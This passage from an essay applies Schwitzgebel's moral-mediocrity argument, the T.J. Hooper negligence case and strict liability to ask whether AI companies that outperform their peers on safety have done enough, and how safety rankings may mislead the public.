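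Schwitzgebel draws on an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing about a ton of fossilised wood a month. Researchers led by the psychologist Robert Cialdini put different signs at the start of the paths. When a sign asked visitors not to take wood, 1.7% took some. When it said many past visitors had taken wood, 8.0% did. Other studies found that households tended to save energy after learning they used more than their neighbours, but those that learned they used less sometimes began to use more.

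In a survey of professors, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60% of the ethicists who replied considered it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the 38% for all the professors. Schwitzgebel suggests that an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may form a lower opinion of everyone and go on eating meat like everyone else.

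Schwitzgebel offers the claim as a conjecture because, he admits, this evidence falls well short of proof. Even with the worst sign, 92% of the park's visitors took nothing, so most of them may have been following a fixed rule. People may also treat others' behaviour as evidence about what is wrong, and revise their standard instead of ignoring it. Many of the studies are small, some have been hard to repeat, and journals may have published mainly the positive results.

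He also has a test for what someone is really aiming at. A student who says they want a B+ should work less after an A and more after a C+. If a C+ only disappoints them, they were hoping for a B+ rather than aiming for it. One could apply this test to a company that says it aims to be safe enough. If it relaxes whenever it is ahead of its rivals and hurries to improve only when it falls behind, it is aiming to match them.

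Schwitzgebel thinks it is somewhat bad, though not terrible, to aim to be about as morally good as our peers. Our peers break promises, judge people unfairly and ignore harms they could easily prevent, and most of us could do better without becoming saints. He also thinks that convenient conclusions, which he calls the Happy Coincidence Defence, are often rationalisations. His example is his own wish to believe that travelling to conferences makes him a better philosopher, teacher and father all at once. The same suspicion is reasonable when an AI company concludes that the most profitable course is also the safest for humanity. The company may be right, since such coincidences do happen, but outsiders should ask for stronger evidence than they would if the conclusion reduced its profits.

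### What can one fairly expect?

People who do no better than their peers can reply that it seems unfair to blame one person for not making a sacrifice that hardly anyone else makes. Schwitzgebel connects this reply with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's phrase "Value Over Replacement Moral Agent", adapted from a baseball statistic that compares a player with an easily available substitute. On this view, anyone who is at least as good as their likely replacement is fine.

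Schwitzgebel answers that some standards don't depend on what others do. A doctor in a Nazi death camp who was kinder than the other doctors still took part in mass murder. For a less extreme case, he imagines an insurance employee who delays a sick person's claim on a flimsy excuse, betting that the person won't sue. The delay is wrong even if most colleagues would do the same. He accepts that it might be unfair to blame this employee more than the colleagues, but thinks they all deserve some blame.

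The reply is much stronger when people can't reasonably do more. If Cole worked until exhausted and nobody could have put in more than 5 units, blaming Cole for the flood would be absurd. Peers are useful evidence here, because if every foreman with similar resources stops at about 5, then 10 may be impossible. But they may also have stopped at 5 because doing more wouldn't have raised their pay. Telling which is true requires knowing what they would have had to give up to do more, which a ranking doesn't include. The excuse also applies better to the foremen, who didn't cause the river to flood, than to a company that was free not to build a dangerous technology.

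Tannenbaum argues in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame* that a person can be morally responsible for harming others, or for failing to help them, even if the person did nothing wrong and deserves no blame. If so, a company that did all anyone could expect may deserve no blame but still be responsible for what happened.

### The tugs and the radios

Courts have long had to decide whether someone who was about as careful as everyone else was careful enough. A well-known American case began in March 1928, when the tugs T. J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the shelter of the Delaware breakwater around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey. The tugs rescued the crews of the last barge in each tow before both barges sank.

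Four other tugs with similar tows had left at about the same time, and all four had taken shelter at the breakwater. At least three of their captains had heard a government weather forecast by radio. The Hooper and the Montrose also had radios, but these were the captains' own sets and didn't work properly. The captain of the Montrose testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the reports.

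In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held the tugs' owner at fault largely by comparing it with its peers. One captain had testified that 90% of the tugs on that coast had radios. Coxe concluded that carrying a radio was an almost universal practice and that the owner therefore had a duty to supply working ones.

The case is famous for the appeal, which Judge Learned Hand decided the following year. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) denied that there was any such custom, because although many captains had brought their own sets, only one company supplied radios. Coxe had counted the radios on board, whereas Hand asked whether owners supplied them, so the two judges did not really disagree about how many were at sea. A comparison with peers can easily change with the definition of what they do.

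Without a custom to rely on, Hand held that the owner could not defend itself by pointing out that most other owners did no more. Common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but it never defines it, because a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges badly needed warning of a storm.

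Hand still treated the other captains' decision to take shelter as evidence of what a prudent person would do, since they had faced the same weather on the same day. But he did not let the industry set the standard. One of the captains admitted that seeing two tugs head for the breakwater had helped him decide to take shelter, so following the crowd sometimes makes people safer.

Courts have since applied the principle to other professions. In 1998, a Vermont court cited Hand together with *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case from Washington State. In that case, the court held that an eye doctor could be negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though the profession's standard practice didn't require the test.

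Hand's reasoning fits some AI safeguards very well. FAR.AI's tests showed that some developers already have strong defences against misuse. A company that could afford better defences could not excuse weaker ones by showing that they were normal for the industry. The reasoning is harder to apply to the control of superintelligence, because nobody has a working method for it. A court would have to ask whether a careful company would build superintelligence without one.

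### When care is not enough

The rule in the tugs' case was still fairly lenient. Coxe noted that the tugs "were not insurers", meaning that their owner had to pay only for losses caused by a lack of reasonable care. If both tugs had carried good radios and an unforecast storm had sunk the barges, their owner would probably have owed nothing.

American law is stricter about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under a rule called strict liability, a company that blasts generally has to pay for the damage it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule applies mainly to uncommon activities that remain seriously dangerous even when done carefully. Driving is dangerous too, but it is common, so courts normally ask whether the driver was careless.

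Suppose a company would earn $100,000 from a blasting job that, even with reasonable care, has a 10% chance of destroying a neighbour's house worth $2 million. The expected damage is $200,000. If the company has to pay only when it is careless, it can take reasonable care, do the job and keep the money, while the neighbour bears the risk. Under strict liability, the company expects to lose $100,000, so it has good reason not to do the job. Strict liability thus covers the decision to do something dangerous as well as the care with which someone does it.

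Under strict liability, a company can't defend itself by showing that it was more careful than its peers. If a blasting company destroys a neighbour's house, it must pay for the house even if it is the most careful blaster in the country. Strict liability could give AI companies a reason to prevent smaller disasters, as long as they can pay for the damage. It can't work for extinction, but the reasoning behind it still applies. A company can't justify its activity by proving that it takes the best available care if the danger would remain intolerable even with that care.

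### Deserving credit and having done enough

Strict liability also shows that we can judge what someone owes without judging their character. The careful blaster may deserve respect for its work and still have to pay. Similarly, whether people deserve credit depends on their effort, motives and sacrifices, but they have done enough only if they have done what the situation requires.

Whether a person did enough is a separate question from how much credit they deserve. Cole, who worked until exhausted and built half of what the village needed, deserves a great deal of credit. A foreman in a village where the river never rises above two feet might do enough in a lazy afternoon and deserve hardly any. Hansson's engineer deserves blame for gambling on a weak bridge, even though it held.

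Judging how well people acted separately from whether their plan is adequate would make arguments about AI companies somewhat less bitter, since someone who calls Anthropic's plan inadequate isn't necessarily accusing its staff of laziness or bad faith. It would also improve incentives, because a group that moves from 4 units to 5 would get more credit than one that does nothing.

### Does praise for the best mislead the public?

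People may wrongly feel reassured when they hear that someone did better than others. A villager who learns only that Cole won the prize for the best flood bank may decide not to move to higher ground. At least one news report has similarly read too much into the published safety grades, calling Anthropic the safest AI company because it ranked first.

It is much less clear how often people draw the wrong conclusion. The energy studies suggest that a favourable comparison can lead people to make less effort, but those households were reading about themselves. If the finding applies to AI at all, it is a reason to worry about how a company responds to its own high rank, but it is little evidence of how the public responds. Readers may even become more worried when they learn that the best company got only a C+.

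A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether ranking the companies misleads people about the risk. Researchers could show one group only the ranking, a second group the ranking and the reviewers' opinion that no company has an adequate plan, and a third group neither. Everyone would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say whether they wanted stricter rules. If people who saw only the ranking were less worried than those who saw nothing, this would suggest that the ranking was misleading them. If adding the reviewers' opinion removed the difference, publishing it beside the ranking could fix the problem.

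Until someone runs such an experiment, those who praise a company can reduce the danger by saying what they are comparing it with and how far it still falls short. Saying "Cole's bank is the highest of the three, and it is less than two-thirds of the height we need" gives Cole full credit and also warns the villagers that they need to leave.
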